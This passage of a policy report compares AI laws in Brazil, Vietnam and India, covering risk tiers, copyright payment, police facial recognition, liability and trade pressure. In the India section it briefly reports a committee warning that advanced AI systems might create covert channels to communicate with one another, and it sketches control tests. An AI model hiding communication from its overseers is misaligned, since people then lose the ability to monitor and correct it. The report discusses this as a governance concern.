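In 2021 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a short bill of general principles on AI. The Senate wanted something more detailed and appointed a commission of jurists, who delivered a draft in December 2022. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as a bill in May 2023. *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, described the bill as largely inspired by European legislation. The jurists had borrowed from the EU's proposed law, which changed a good deal before the EU adopted it, especially on general-purpose models.

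A Senate committee then rewrote the draft several times. The committee had received 149 amendments by late November 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), and almost 200 by the end, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The full Senate approved the final draft on 10 December in a symbolic vote, which does not record individual votes. Congresso em Foco named three senators who declared their opposition, so later descriptions of the vote as unanimous are wrong.

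The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights organisation. The next step was a report by the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who can propose a new text. Ribeiro had not finished the report by 9 June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also mentioned other bills blocking the agenda and the need for an agreement with the Senate, which must consider any changes the deputies make.

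In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill had not become law by 30 July, when Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset, and there is no sign of a vote or a finished report since. The Senate's version therefore remains the current text.

The deputies' term ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill that came from the Senate survives into the next term, but a special committee does not. If the Chamber does not vote in the next few weeks, the new deputies will probably have to form another committee and choose a rapporteur again.

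### The Senate's text and the AI Act

| Subject | EU AI Act | Brazil's Senate text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Include social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition at work and school | Include social scoring by the state, harmful manipulation and autonomous weapons | Mostly borrowed; weapons added, emotion recognition moved to high risk |
| High-risk systems | Eight areas, plus safety components of regulated products | One list, including hiring, education, essential services, medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles | Borrowed and rearranged |
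| Rights of affected people | Explanation of some high-risk decisions | Information and non-discrimination at every risk level; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems | Expanded |
| General-purpose models | Basic duties for all; more above a compute threshold | Risk assessment for all; more where there is systemic risk | Compute threshold dropped |
| Copyright | Respect for opt-outs; summary of training data | Similar duties, plus payment | Payment added |
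| Live facial recognition by police | Banned with three exceptions | Banned with broader exceptions | Weakened |
| Regulator | National authorities, and the AI Office for models | Data protection authority coordinating existing regulators | Local design |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million (about $9.6 million) | Taken from Brazil's privacy law |

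In the bill, the Senate defined only two levels of risk, excessive and high. Systems below those levels have lighter duties and no separate label. Some press accounts describe more levels. Vilela, for example, listed four (excessive, high, medium and low).

Brazil's high-risk list avoids the main problem with Kenya's bill. It mostly names decisions and functions, such as filtering job applicants or deciding who qualifies for welfare, and does not list farming as a sector. An app that identifies crop diseases from photographs would normally not be subject to the high-risk duties in Brazil, as in Europe.

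The Senate shortened the list of high-risk uses. The jurists' draft included credit scoring, but the Senate's text omits it. A borrower would have to argue that a loan is an essential private service, a category the text does cover. The EU's list names credit scoring, so copying it more closely here would give borrowers clearer protection.

Senators also removed the high-risk classification for the algorithms that social media platforms use to recommend and distribute content, along with passages on the integrity of information. The opposition leader, Marcos Rogério, told reporters that these passages could harm freedom of expression, according to Brasil de Fato. André Fernandes of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights groups, replied that the changes diluted the bill.

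The platforms had reason to welcome the cuts. Before the vote, Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and the national industry confederation, CNI, were resisting the bill. But they were not solely responsible for the cuts. The final text came out of a deal between the parties, and an opinion article in Brasil de Fato accused President Lula's government of helping to weaken a bill it had publicly supported.

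### Rights against automated decisions

Brazil's drafters gave individual rights a more prominent place than the EU did. Most of the AI Act consists of rules for companies, although it lets people ask for an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. The Brazilian text begins with the people affected, who would all have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system and to be protected from unlawful discrimination. If a high-risk system produced a decision with significant effects, they could also ask for an explanation, challenge the decision and have a human review it.

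The right to human review would fill a gap in Brazilian law. The country's 2018 data protection law, which follows the GDPR closely, lets people ask for a review of decisions made solely by computer. Congress tried to require that a person carry out the review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed this in 2019, so companies can use another automated system to do it.

Discrimination also gets more attention in the Brazilian bill than in the European Act. As introduced, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) defined indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule or practice that can disadvantage members of a particular group. Recruitment software could fall under this definition if it marked down applicants from certain postcodes and so rejected a larger share of Black applicants, even if nobody intended that result. The Brazilian jurists wrote this concept into the AI bill, while EU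 law has a similar one in separate equality directives. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argued that regulation was essential to stop AI from perpetuating structural discrimination.

Deputies have started to consider some of these rights separately. In June 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved a bill on consumers' rights that includes human review and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The committee also approved a bill to apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). Neither is law yet, but they would cover part of bill 2338 without requiring agreement on copyright or facial recognition.

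### General-purpose models without a compute threshold

The jurists' draft, delivered a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, dealt only briefly with general-purpose AI. Senators added most of the rules on general-purpose AI in 2024. Every developer of a general-purpose or generative system would have to assess the system's expected risks before release. A developer that found systemic risk would also have to test the system, reduce the foreseeable risks, document those it could not reduce and publish a summary of the training data.

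Brazil's definition of systemic risk depends on whether a system could have significant harmful effects on fundamental rights and, unlike the EU's, has no compute threshold. This lets a regulator act against a small model that causes serious harm, such as one built to produce sexual images of children. But a university team in Recife cannot use its training compute to show that its model falls outside the definition, as a team in Lisbon could. The regulator could solve this with guidance that exempts small models unless there is evidence of danger.

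The bill would also apply to the foreign companies that supply the most capable models used in Brazil. These companies would be reluctant to leave a market of more than 200 million people, so Brazil could ask them for the risk documents they already prepare for the EU.

### Paying for training data

The copyright chapter is the largest Brazilian addition. The only copyright provision in the jurists' original draft was an exception that let research bodies, journalists, museums and libraries use protected works for automated analysis under certain conditions. The Senate kept a version of that exception and added duties for commercial developers, who would have to publish a list of the protected content they used, respect an author's refusal to allow its use, and pay for what they used.

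Authors could negotiate alone or through collective bodies, such as those that already collect royalties for musicians. The payment would have to be reasonable and take account of the developer's size and the effect on competition. Foreign authors could claim payment only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent rights.

Musicians, other artists and news publishers lobbied for payment, and the issue is still open in the Chamber. At an August 2026 debate held by Congress's Social Communication Council, experts and government representatives said the law should protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) lists paying journalists for material used by AI tools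 among the questions discussed.

The case for payment is that developers earn money from models trained on songs, books and articles whose authors receive nothing, and a translator or illustrator may then lose work to the same model. The case against it is strongest for Brazilian developers, because copyright law usually applies where the copying takes place. A company that trains in California can argue that Brazil has no claim, but a start-up that trains in São Paulo cannot. Unless the Chamber ties payment to selling a model in Brazil, the rule could be easiest to enforce against local companies, even though it is aimed at the largest foreign ones.

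The cost would depend mostly on a price that nobody has set. Suppose a start-up trains a Portuguese model on 100 billion words, half of them protected, and agrees to pay R$20 per million protected words:

50,000 million-word units × R$20 = R$1 million (about $190,000)

At R$200 per million words, the payment would be R$10 million. These prices are illustrative, but they show why a small company cannot plan around a requirement for "reasonable" payment. Exempting developers below a set size would protect start-ups at little cost to authors, who stand to earn far more from the largest companies.

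### Facial recognition by police

Brazil's draft ban on live facial recognition in public places has the same form as the EU's, but its exceptions give police more room. They could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior approval, if there is no other way to obtain the evidence and the offence is not a minor one. They could also use it:

- to look for missing people and victims of crime, or to respond to a grave and imminent threat to life or physical safety
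- to catch someone in the act of committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, provided they inform a judge immediately
- to recapture fugitives, carry out arrest warrants and enforce other restrictions ordered by a court

The last exception could cover most of what police want to do. Brazil has hundreds of thousands of outstanding warrants at any time, including some for unpaid child support, which is a civil matter. To find one wanted person in a crowd, a camera has to scan everyone. The EU allows searches for suspects only in listed serious crimes and normally requires approval for the search itself. Under the Brazilian text, the judge who signed the arrest warrant may never have considered whether police should scan a carnival crowd to carry it out.

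Supporters can say that a judge has already ordered the arrest of the people being sought. But the software can match the wrong person, and false matches may affect some groups more than others. The Network of Security Observatories, a Brazilian research group, examined arrests made with facial recognition in 2019 and found that about 90% of the people whose race it could identify were Black. The sample included only a few dozen people and had no comparison with ordinary arrests, so it cannot show that the software caused the disparity. The finding is still a reason for legislators to require published error rates and a human check before an arrest, which they can do without copying the EU's exceptions.

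### A coordinator instead of a new regulator

Brazil's senators chose to build on existing institutions, whereas Kenya's proposed a new AI Commissioner. Under the Brazilian text, the data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate a national system, the SIA, in which the central bank, the health regulator and others would supervise AI in their own sectors. The ANPD would write general rules and cover areas that have no regulator, such as recruitment.

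The arrangement suits a country that already has capable sector regulators. A bank would keep one main supervisor for its lending, and the central bank could check AI systems during inspections it already makes. But the ANPD is a young authority, and the government gave it further duties on children's online safety in 2025. It would have to coordinate older, more powerful agencies.

Bill 2338 also raised a constitutional problem because it came from a senator, and Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies. The government has since sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA, which should remove the objection. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned in May that the main bill, if left unchanged, could produce unpredictability instead of the predictability it promised.

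### What the bill might cost

The government does not appear to have published an estimate of the bill's compliance costs. The nearest guide is again the European estimate used for the Kenyan start-up, about €11,000–15,000 in the first year. Researchers calculated it by multiplying the estimated hours for each task by European wages.

Brazilian wages would usually lower the figure, while some of the bill's additions would raise it. For example, anyone who puts a high-risk system on the market would have to assess its effect on people's rights, which the EU requires only of certain deployers. The bigger difference from Kenya is the number of firms affected, because most Brazilian start-ups in farming, retail or logistics would not be high-risk.

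Small companies would also find Brazil's fines easier to survive. A start-up with a turnover of $77,000, the size used in the Kenyan example, would face a maximum of about $1,500 under Brazil's 2% rule and about $38,000 under Kenya's bill. The R$50 million cap helps the largest companies more, because a platform with R$10 billion in Brazilian revenue could be fined no more than 0.5% of that revenue per violation.

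Delay also has drawbacks. The industry federation of Minas Gerais state, FIEMG (2025), wrote that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty for companies adopting AI. This suggests that not all of industry wants to go without a law, though it doesn't amount to support for the Senate's text.

### The rules that arrived first

While Congress debated, two bodies used powers they already had. The National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of Brazil's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The country had about 80 million pending court cases, and judges were already using AI to sort files and draft documents.

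The resolution borrows risk tiers and applies them to court work. Courts may not use systems that prevent human review, or that predict from someone's personality or behaviour whether they will commit a crime. High-risk uses include weighing evidence and deciding whether facts amount to a crime, and courts must monitor such systems and assess their impact. Low-risk uses include transcription, searching past judgments and drafting text, as long as the judge directs and checks the draft.

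Judges may use commercial language models only as an aid, and they may not enter confidential case files into outside services. Courts must register their AI systems on a national platform called Sinapses. The council can enforce these rules through its normal supervision of courts and judges, but it has no authority over the Supreme Court.

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, runs elections as well as judging disputes about them, and it writes detailed campaign rules before each vote. In 2024 it required campaigns to label AI-generated content and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. A candidate who uses one can lose the right to stand, or lose the seat after winning. Resolution 23.755, adopted in March 2026, went further in two ways:

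- Nobody could publish new AI-made or AI-altered material showing a candidate or other public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.
- Companies that provide AI systems had to stop them from recommending candidates, even when a user asked.

The chatbot rule is unusual because it applies to the companies behind the models, including those based abroad. It still regulates only one use, so a developer can comply by changing how its assistant answers questions about Brazilian elections, without testing or retraining the model. Startupi described the electoral court's demands as immediate and severe, in contrast to the legal vacuum left by Congress.

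These resolutions have practical advantages over a general law. Each issuing body knows its field, has staff who can detect breaches, and can impose a penalty that matters to the people it supervises. A candidate who risks losing a seat has more reason to comply than a platform facing a fine of 0.5% of its revenue. The electoral court can also revise its rules every two years, which suits a technology that changes faster than Congress legislates.

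The main weakness of rules issued by individual public bodies is their limited coverage. No body has the same authority over every employer or landlord, and a worker rejected by hiring software is not protected by rules about judges and candidates. The rule on chatbots also raises a concern about legitimacy, because a court issued it rather than elected legislators, and the same court will judge disputes over it. A developing country with a respected central bank or election authority could still start this way, provided the law sets clear limits on that body and the public can challenge its decisions elsewhere.

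### Tariffs and digital rules

Brazil's digital policies have also brought it into conflict with the US. In July 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US government to retaliate against foreign practices that it considers unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. On 15 July 2026, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. It gave six grounds, one of which was digital trade and electronic payments. The others included ethanol and illegal deforestation. The tariff took effect a week later, on top of a 10% tariff already in force, according to *USTR Announces Final Section 301 Tariff Action on Brazil* (2026).

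None of the digital findings concerned AI. According to GHY's *USTR Finds Brazil Trade Practices Actionable Under Section 301*, USTR objected to confidential court orders requiring American social media companies to remove content and suspend accounts, including those of some US residents. It also objected to Pix, the free instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank. *Brazil's Pix becomes a trade flashpoint with the US* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 160 million people had registered for Pix by early 2025.

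The Brazilian government disputed both findings in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026). It argued that the court orders came from ordinary criminal and electoral cases and that the same law applies to Brazilian companies. It added that Google had been the largest initiator of payments through Pix and that the US Federal Reserve runs its own instant-payment system. It also noted that USTR had declined, for the time being, to make findings on two subjects closer to European regulation: limits on sending personal data abroad, and a 2025 Brazilian Supreme Court decision that made platforms liable for more of what their users post.

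Brazil developed Pix itself, and its judges issued the disputed orders under Brazilian law. A government that avoids European-style rules to stay on good terms with Washington could therefore still face tariffs over policies it designed itself. Both American complaints concern policies that affect large US companies. By that measure, the part of bill 2338 most likely to draw a similar complaint is the duty to pay for training data, which has no equivalent in the AI Act.

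Trade pressure has changed digital policy elsewhere. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In an October 2025 agreement with the US, Malaysia promised not to impose such taxes on American companies. Both cases involved taxes, which a government can withdraw quickly, and neither shows what would happen to a law on AI.

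No public evidence shows that American pressure altered Brazil's AI bill. The Senate approved its text before Trump returned to office and seven months before the investigation began. The Chamber has published no replacement that would show a change, and Motta gave domestic reasons for the delay. Deputies may still have wanted to avoid another dispute during the tariff talks, but the delay alone doesn't show whether they did.

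A vote on another bill suggests that US pressure has limited effect. On 26 November 2026, Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* reported a proposed 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and new charges on sugar. A week later, the Chamber of Deputies approved a bill that would let Brazil's competition authority impose special obligations on the largest digital companies, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The deputies rejected an amendment that would have given Congress the final say over which companies the bill covers. The bill still needs the Senate's approval, but the Chamber voted on it despite the tariff threat, while the AI bill waited.

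## Vietnam's national AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 10 December 2025, ten weeks after the government opened a draft to public comment. Brazil's bill, by comparison, has been in Congress since 2023. The Vietnamese law took effect on 1 March 2026, and by August the government had supplied much of the detail that legislators left out. If the timetable holds, Vietnam will apply its high-risk rules from March 2027, nine months before the EU applies the main high-risk rules in its AI Act.

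### A quick law with the details to follow

Consultation on the law began on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Authorisation of high risk AI systems in Law on Artificial Intelligence*. Drafting was fast, with the second version of the text dated 6 October and the fifth 10 October. In December, 429 of 434 deputies voted for the law, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). Near-unanimous votes are normal in Vietnam, a one-party state. A statement quoted in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) said the law was urgently needed to "institutionalise the Politburo’s resolutions", which means turning decisions by the Communist Party's leaders into legislation.

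The deputies left details to the government in 18 of the law's 35 articles, going by the English translation on the government's news site, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Instrument | In force | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Law 134/2025 | 1 March 2026 | Risk tiers, main duties, liability, support for firms |
| Decree 142/2026 | 1 May 2026 | Classification procedure, labelling, incident reports, sandbox |
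| Decision 33/2026 | 15 August 2026 | List of 46 high-risk systems |

This way of legislating was hard on companies. Vietnam already had an AI chapter in its Law on Digital Technology Industry, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new law repealed that chapter two months later. Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* records that the government adopted Decree 142 on 30 April, and it took effect the next day. Providers had no grace period before they had to mark AI-generated audio, images and video, according to the law firm VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). They had seen a draft in February but had one day to adjust to the final text.

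The prime minister issued the list of high-risk systems on 30 June, so for the law's first four months no provider could be sure whether its product was high-risk. Founders in Kenya would face the same uncertainty under Kenya's bill, but in Vietnam it ended fairly soon.

### Who decides that a system is high-risk

The provider classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk before anyone uses it. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to people, organisations or the state. Medium-risk systems could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. The provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any high- or medium-risk system. A deployer keeps the provider's classification unless the deployer changes the system in a way that adds risk. Officials can order a new classification if they find the first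 one wrong.

Providers need little judgment to tell whether a system is high-risk. Only systems on the prime minister's list carry the high-risk duties, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) breaks down the list's 46 entries: 31 on transport, seven on ethnic and religious affairs, three on education, two on healthcare, two on banking and one on the courts.

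Like Brazil's list, Vietnam's names functions instead of whole sectors, so it would not include the Nakuru farm app. But it leaves out several areas that the EU covers, including hiring, policing and migration.

The list is also narrow within the sectors it covers. The two healthcare entries concern surgical robots and other machines that treat patients without a clinician confirming each change. A tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act but appears to fall outside the Vietnamese list. If only nurses used it, the hospital would probably treat it as low-risk. Yet a patient having a heart attack could die if the tool placed them at the back of the queue. The law directs ministries to set stricter rules for AI in healthcare, so the health ministry could still close this gap.

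Many entries apply only when no human reviews the output. Credit scoring, for instance, is listed if the bank grants loans without a credit officer's independent approval. This gives banks a cheap way to comply that may also improve decisions, but officers could equally approve decisions without properly reviewing them. An officer who signs off 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Under the EU's rules, adding an officer's signature would not take a credit-scoring system out of the high-risk class.

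### A traffic-light system under the law

Suppose a company in Da Nang sells the city software that watches junctions through cameras and controls the traffic lights. The company is the provider and the city's transport department is the deployer. They would have to take these steps:

1. The company checks the list, which includes AI-based traffic signalling, and prepares a file explaining the classification.
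2. It sets up a risk management system suited to the product's purpose and scale, a duty that Nam Dương explains in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* It also checks the quality of its data, keeps logs and makes sure an operator can take over the lights.
3. It completes a conformity assessment. Decision 33 specifies for each entry whether an outside body must certify the system or the provider may assess it alone.
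4. It notifies the ministry and publishes the assessment result through a national AI portal.
5. The department uses the software only for its stated purpose and keeps staff able to intervene. It also writes an impact report, which it must publish except for secrets and personal data.

These duties are close to the EU's for similar systems. Vietnamese law differs more in what happens after a system fails. If a fault turns the lights green in both directions and a motorcyclist is hurt, the company must fix or suspend the system and report the incident within 72 hours. The department must compensate the motorcyclist even if everyone followed the rules, and can then seek reimbursement from the company. The department avoids liability only if the victim caused the harm deliberately, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. If a hacker caused the fault, the hacker is liable, together with the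 department or the company if either was at fault for letting the hacker in.

The AI Act has no such rule, and European product liability law requires the victim to show a defect. Vietnam's version is better for the motorcyclist, but it could be hard on a small supplier, because a large customer can insist on a contract that makes the supplier repay everything. The list also matters more because the rule covers only high-risk systems. A patient harmed by the triage tool would have to rely on ordinary civil law.

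The size of fines is still unclear because the law allows administrative penalties and prosecution but leaves the amounts to the government. A draft decree on the wider digital technology industry would cap fines for organisations at VND 200 million (about $7,600), according to LuatVietnam's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million*. If the government chose a similar cap for AI, a compensation claim or an order to suspend its product would threaten a large company much more than a fine.

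### Duties on foreign providers

Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, they also need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A foreign provider of a medium-risk chatbot needs none of these but must still notify the ministry and tell users they are dealing with AI.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law lets the prime minister list important AI applications in essential sectors and requires those applications to run on national AI infrastructure. A foreign cloud company might lose customers in those sectors unless its data centres became part of that infrastructure.

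### What Vietnam borrowed and then cut

Vietnam's law clearly draws on the EU AI Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the law's concepts as lifted from the Act. The Vietnamese definition of an AI system is nearly identical to the European one, which Musthafa and Arundhati quote in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (2025). In both, a machine-based system infers from its inputs how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". In *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie also found many discrepancies and vague points in the law, despite its familiar terms.

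Science minister Nguyen Manh Hung told deputies that the law's safeguards for high-risk systems drew on the EU and South Korea, while its measures to promote AI resembled Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

The October 2025 drafts were much closer to the AI Act than the final law is. The table uses the 10 October draft, VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025).

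| Subject | EU AI Act | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned for state bodies and companies | No specific ban |
| Scraping faces to build databases | Banned | Banned if unlawful | No specific ban; data protection law applies |
| General-purpose models | Basic duties, and more for systemic risk | Similar | No separate duties |
| Explaining decisions | For some high-risk systems | For high-risk systems, on request | General description of how the system works |
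| Fully automated decisions by state bodies | Human oversight if high-risk | Banned if they directly affect rights, unless another law allows them | Officials remain responsible |
| Harm despite compliance | No compensation rule | No strict liability if the firm proved it had managed the risks | Deployer of a high-risk system pays |
| Liability insurance | Not required | Insurance or equivalent required for high-risk systems | Encouraged |

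The biggest cut was to the rules on general-purpose models. VIBonline's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), an earlier draft dated 6 October, would have given the government six months to set a compute threshold for systemic risk. The later draft would have let officials ban a non-compliant model from the Vietnamese market. The law mentions general-purpose models only in its plans to develop them, although anyone who trains or adapts a model must help deal with serious incidents. According to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high medium and low*, providers classify a model under Decree 142 only when it is part of a particular system.

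Almost all of Vietnam's rules therefore govern how AI is used. The cut spared universities and companies that want to build Vietnamese-language models, and the state, which plans to fund such models. But the government gave up a legal basis for demanding safety documents from foreign developers.

Only some of the cuts favoured business. Companies gained from weaker duties to explain decisions and from optional insurance, but deployers lost a defence against compensation claims. Dropping the ban on social scoring and weakening the limit on automated decisions gave officials more freedom.

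### Money and trials for local firms

Vietnam's law promises small firms free template documents and training, as well as help with the cost of conformity assessments. They can also apply for vouchers to pay for computing power, data, language models and technical advice. A new national fund, which may accept the risk of failed projects, will invest in infrastructure, research, companies and training.

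If the state pays, this could remove much of the burden that worried Kenya's senators. But the law sets no budget for the fund or value for the vouchers, so small firms must assess their products without knowing how much of the promised money they will get.

Vietnam's sandbox is more useful than Kenya's proposed version because officials can accept the results of a trial as a conformity assessment, or reduce other duties. Decree 142 sorts trials into three levels, and VCI Legal explains that the highest covers sensitive personal data, state secrets and systems connected to critical infrastructure. A firm running such a trial needs confirmation from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. This might include a start-up testing a diagnostic tool on patient records.

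### Nine months of results

The law has been in force for nine months, but no listed system has yet had to meet the high-risk duties. Systems already running when Decision 33 took effect on 15 August have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Those launched in the following six months also have until 1 March 2027. Compliance figures for high-risk systems would mean little before that date.

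The government's own preparations were behind in the spring. In May, VCI Legal reported that the portal was not yet operating and that it was unclear which organisations could carry out assessments. Tilleke & Gibbins also found that the government had announced no other formal way to file the required notices. A provider could therefore be legally required to notify the ministry but have no official way to do so. Similar delays led the EU to postpone its high-risk rules. If Vietnam has too few assessors by March, it will have to postpone too, let products through with weak checks, or keep them off the market.

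There appear to be no published figures on fines under the law or on its effect on investment. Any change in AI investment in 2026 would be hard to attribute to the law, because the wider digital technology law, which has its own incentives, took effect only two months earlier. Better evidence could come from the portal, where the law requires officials to publish assessment results and penalties. A year or two of those records would show whether anyone checks the systems and whether state bodies face sanctions.

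### Does the law bind the state?

A one-party state could use an AI law to control companies and citizens without restricting itself. Much in Vietnam's law supports this objection. It excludes AI used solely for defence, security and cryptography, and policing is not among the six sectors on its high-risk list. It has no limits like the EU's on police use of facial recognition. It bans false content that could seriously harm national security or public order, which is broad enough that it could be used against critics as well as fraudsters. The Ministry of Public Security has separately proposed tougher penalties for false content made with AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

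The scope of Vietnam's exemption, like that of the AI Act's, largely depends on how officials read one word, in this case "solely". Vietnam is expanding its road cameras for both traffic control and public order, according to Nhan Dan's *Applying AI in traffic management*. In one ward of Thanh Hóa province, more than 500 cameras already serve both purposes, as Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam approves national smart traffic system plan to 2050* (2026) shows. On a plain reading, such mixed systems fall within the law. The draft of 6 October said explicitly that the law would cover their civilian functions, but the final text omits this statement.

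The law puts some limits on civilian officials. Agencies that run high-risk systems must write impact reports, and a city that controls traffic lights with AI seems to be as liable for accidents as a private deployer. The seven entries on ethnic and religious affairs largely cover software used in government decisions, such as systems that reject applications or suspend benefits on suspicion of fraud. They also cover systems that infer a person's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. Vietnam requires safeguards for these systems, though the EU goes further and bans those that infer race or religion from biometric data.

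These limits may be hard to enforce because the science ministry would have to supervise other parts of the same government, including a more powerful police ministry. The law creates no independent regulator, and it gives outside groups no right to sue like the one the Katiba Institute used in Kenya. Officials can also withhold parts of an impact report as state secrets. The objection is therefore strongest for police and security agencies, which the law barely regulates. It is weaker for transport departments and hospitals, where the government has its own reasons to want systems that work and an injured person may be able to claim compensation.

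## India's choice of guidelines over a new law

While Vietnam was preparing its AI law, India's government chose to issue guidelines instead. In November 2025 it published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the engineering institute IIT Madras. The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that India needed no separate AI law "at this stage". Less than a year later, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

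### Principles, bodies and existing law

The committee adapted its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; being "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most would fit any country's code of ethics, but innovation over restraint is distinctive. It means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution.

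India generally governs applications of AI through each sector's regulators rather than regulating the underlying technology. An annex to the guidelines matches seven kinds of harm with existing laws. For example, it lists the IT Act and the criminal code for deepfake impersonation, and disability, caste and wage laws for biased hiring software. It has no entry for a government office that wrongly denies someone a benefit.

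The committee also looked for gaps in these laws. Indian law forbids doctors from revealing the sex of a foetus, because some parents abort girls, and the committee wanted the law reviewed in case people use AI to determine the sex from medical images. A European text would probably not include this example, but the guidelines' definition of an AI system is close to the EU's and Vietnam's, and all three resemble a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

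Three bodies are meant to hold the approach together:

- An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate ministries and regulators.
- A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group.
- The AI Safety Institute, which already existed, would test systems, draft standards and represent India abroad.

The guidelines cannot give any of these bodies the power to fine a company or inspect its model. Enforcement stays with existing regulators such as the central bank. This suits lending and insurance, but no comparable regulator supervises a state government's welfare office.

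The committee also relies on what it calls techno-legal measures, which build legal requirements into software. For example, DEPA, India's data-sharing system for finance, automatically rejects a lender's request for a customer's records unless it includes a digital token showing that the customer has consented. This works well for rules that a computer can check, but it is much harder to write a protocol that judges whether a refused loan was fair. The committee also acknowledged that a version of DEPA for AI training would do little about a model's effects after training.

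The Indian government also supports AI development financially. By August 2025 it was offering start-ups and researchers access to more than 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised prices. It had also chosen four start-ups to develop Indian models and would cover up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of that support as grants and the rest in exchange for shares.

### Testing whether a system can be controlled

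The committee listed loss of control as one of six categories of AI risk. It warned that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate with one another, and recommended that people be able to review or override a system at critical decision points. Where people are too slow to do this, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits. It also said critical sectors should have regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting procedures.

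These are sensible precautions, but the committee did not specify which systems to test, what the tester should try, or what result should stop a release. In a control test of software that balances an electricity grid, for example, engineers could order it to stop in the middle of a task, feed it a false sensor reading, and measure how long it takes to hand over to an operator. The guidelines leave such details to the Safety Institute and the sector regulators.

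The Institute could run tests like these on any model whose weights are public. For a closed model, it would need the developer's cooperation, which the guidelines do not require. The EU's rules are stronger here because they require developers of systemic-risk models to carry out tests.

### Binding rules on deepfakes and personal data

India has more binding rules than its reputation for a light touch suggests.

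| Measure | Date | Binding? | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | No | Anyone developing or deploying AI |
| Data protection rules | Issued November 2025, main duties due May 2027 | Yes | Organisations that hold personal data |
| New Delhi commitments | 19 February 2026 | No | Companies that joined |
| Synthetic media rules | 20 February 2026 | Yes | Online platforms |
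| Duty to obey ministry advisories | Under consideration in August 2026 | It would be | Online platforms |
| AI law | Consultation paper overdue in December 2026 | It would be | Undecided |

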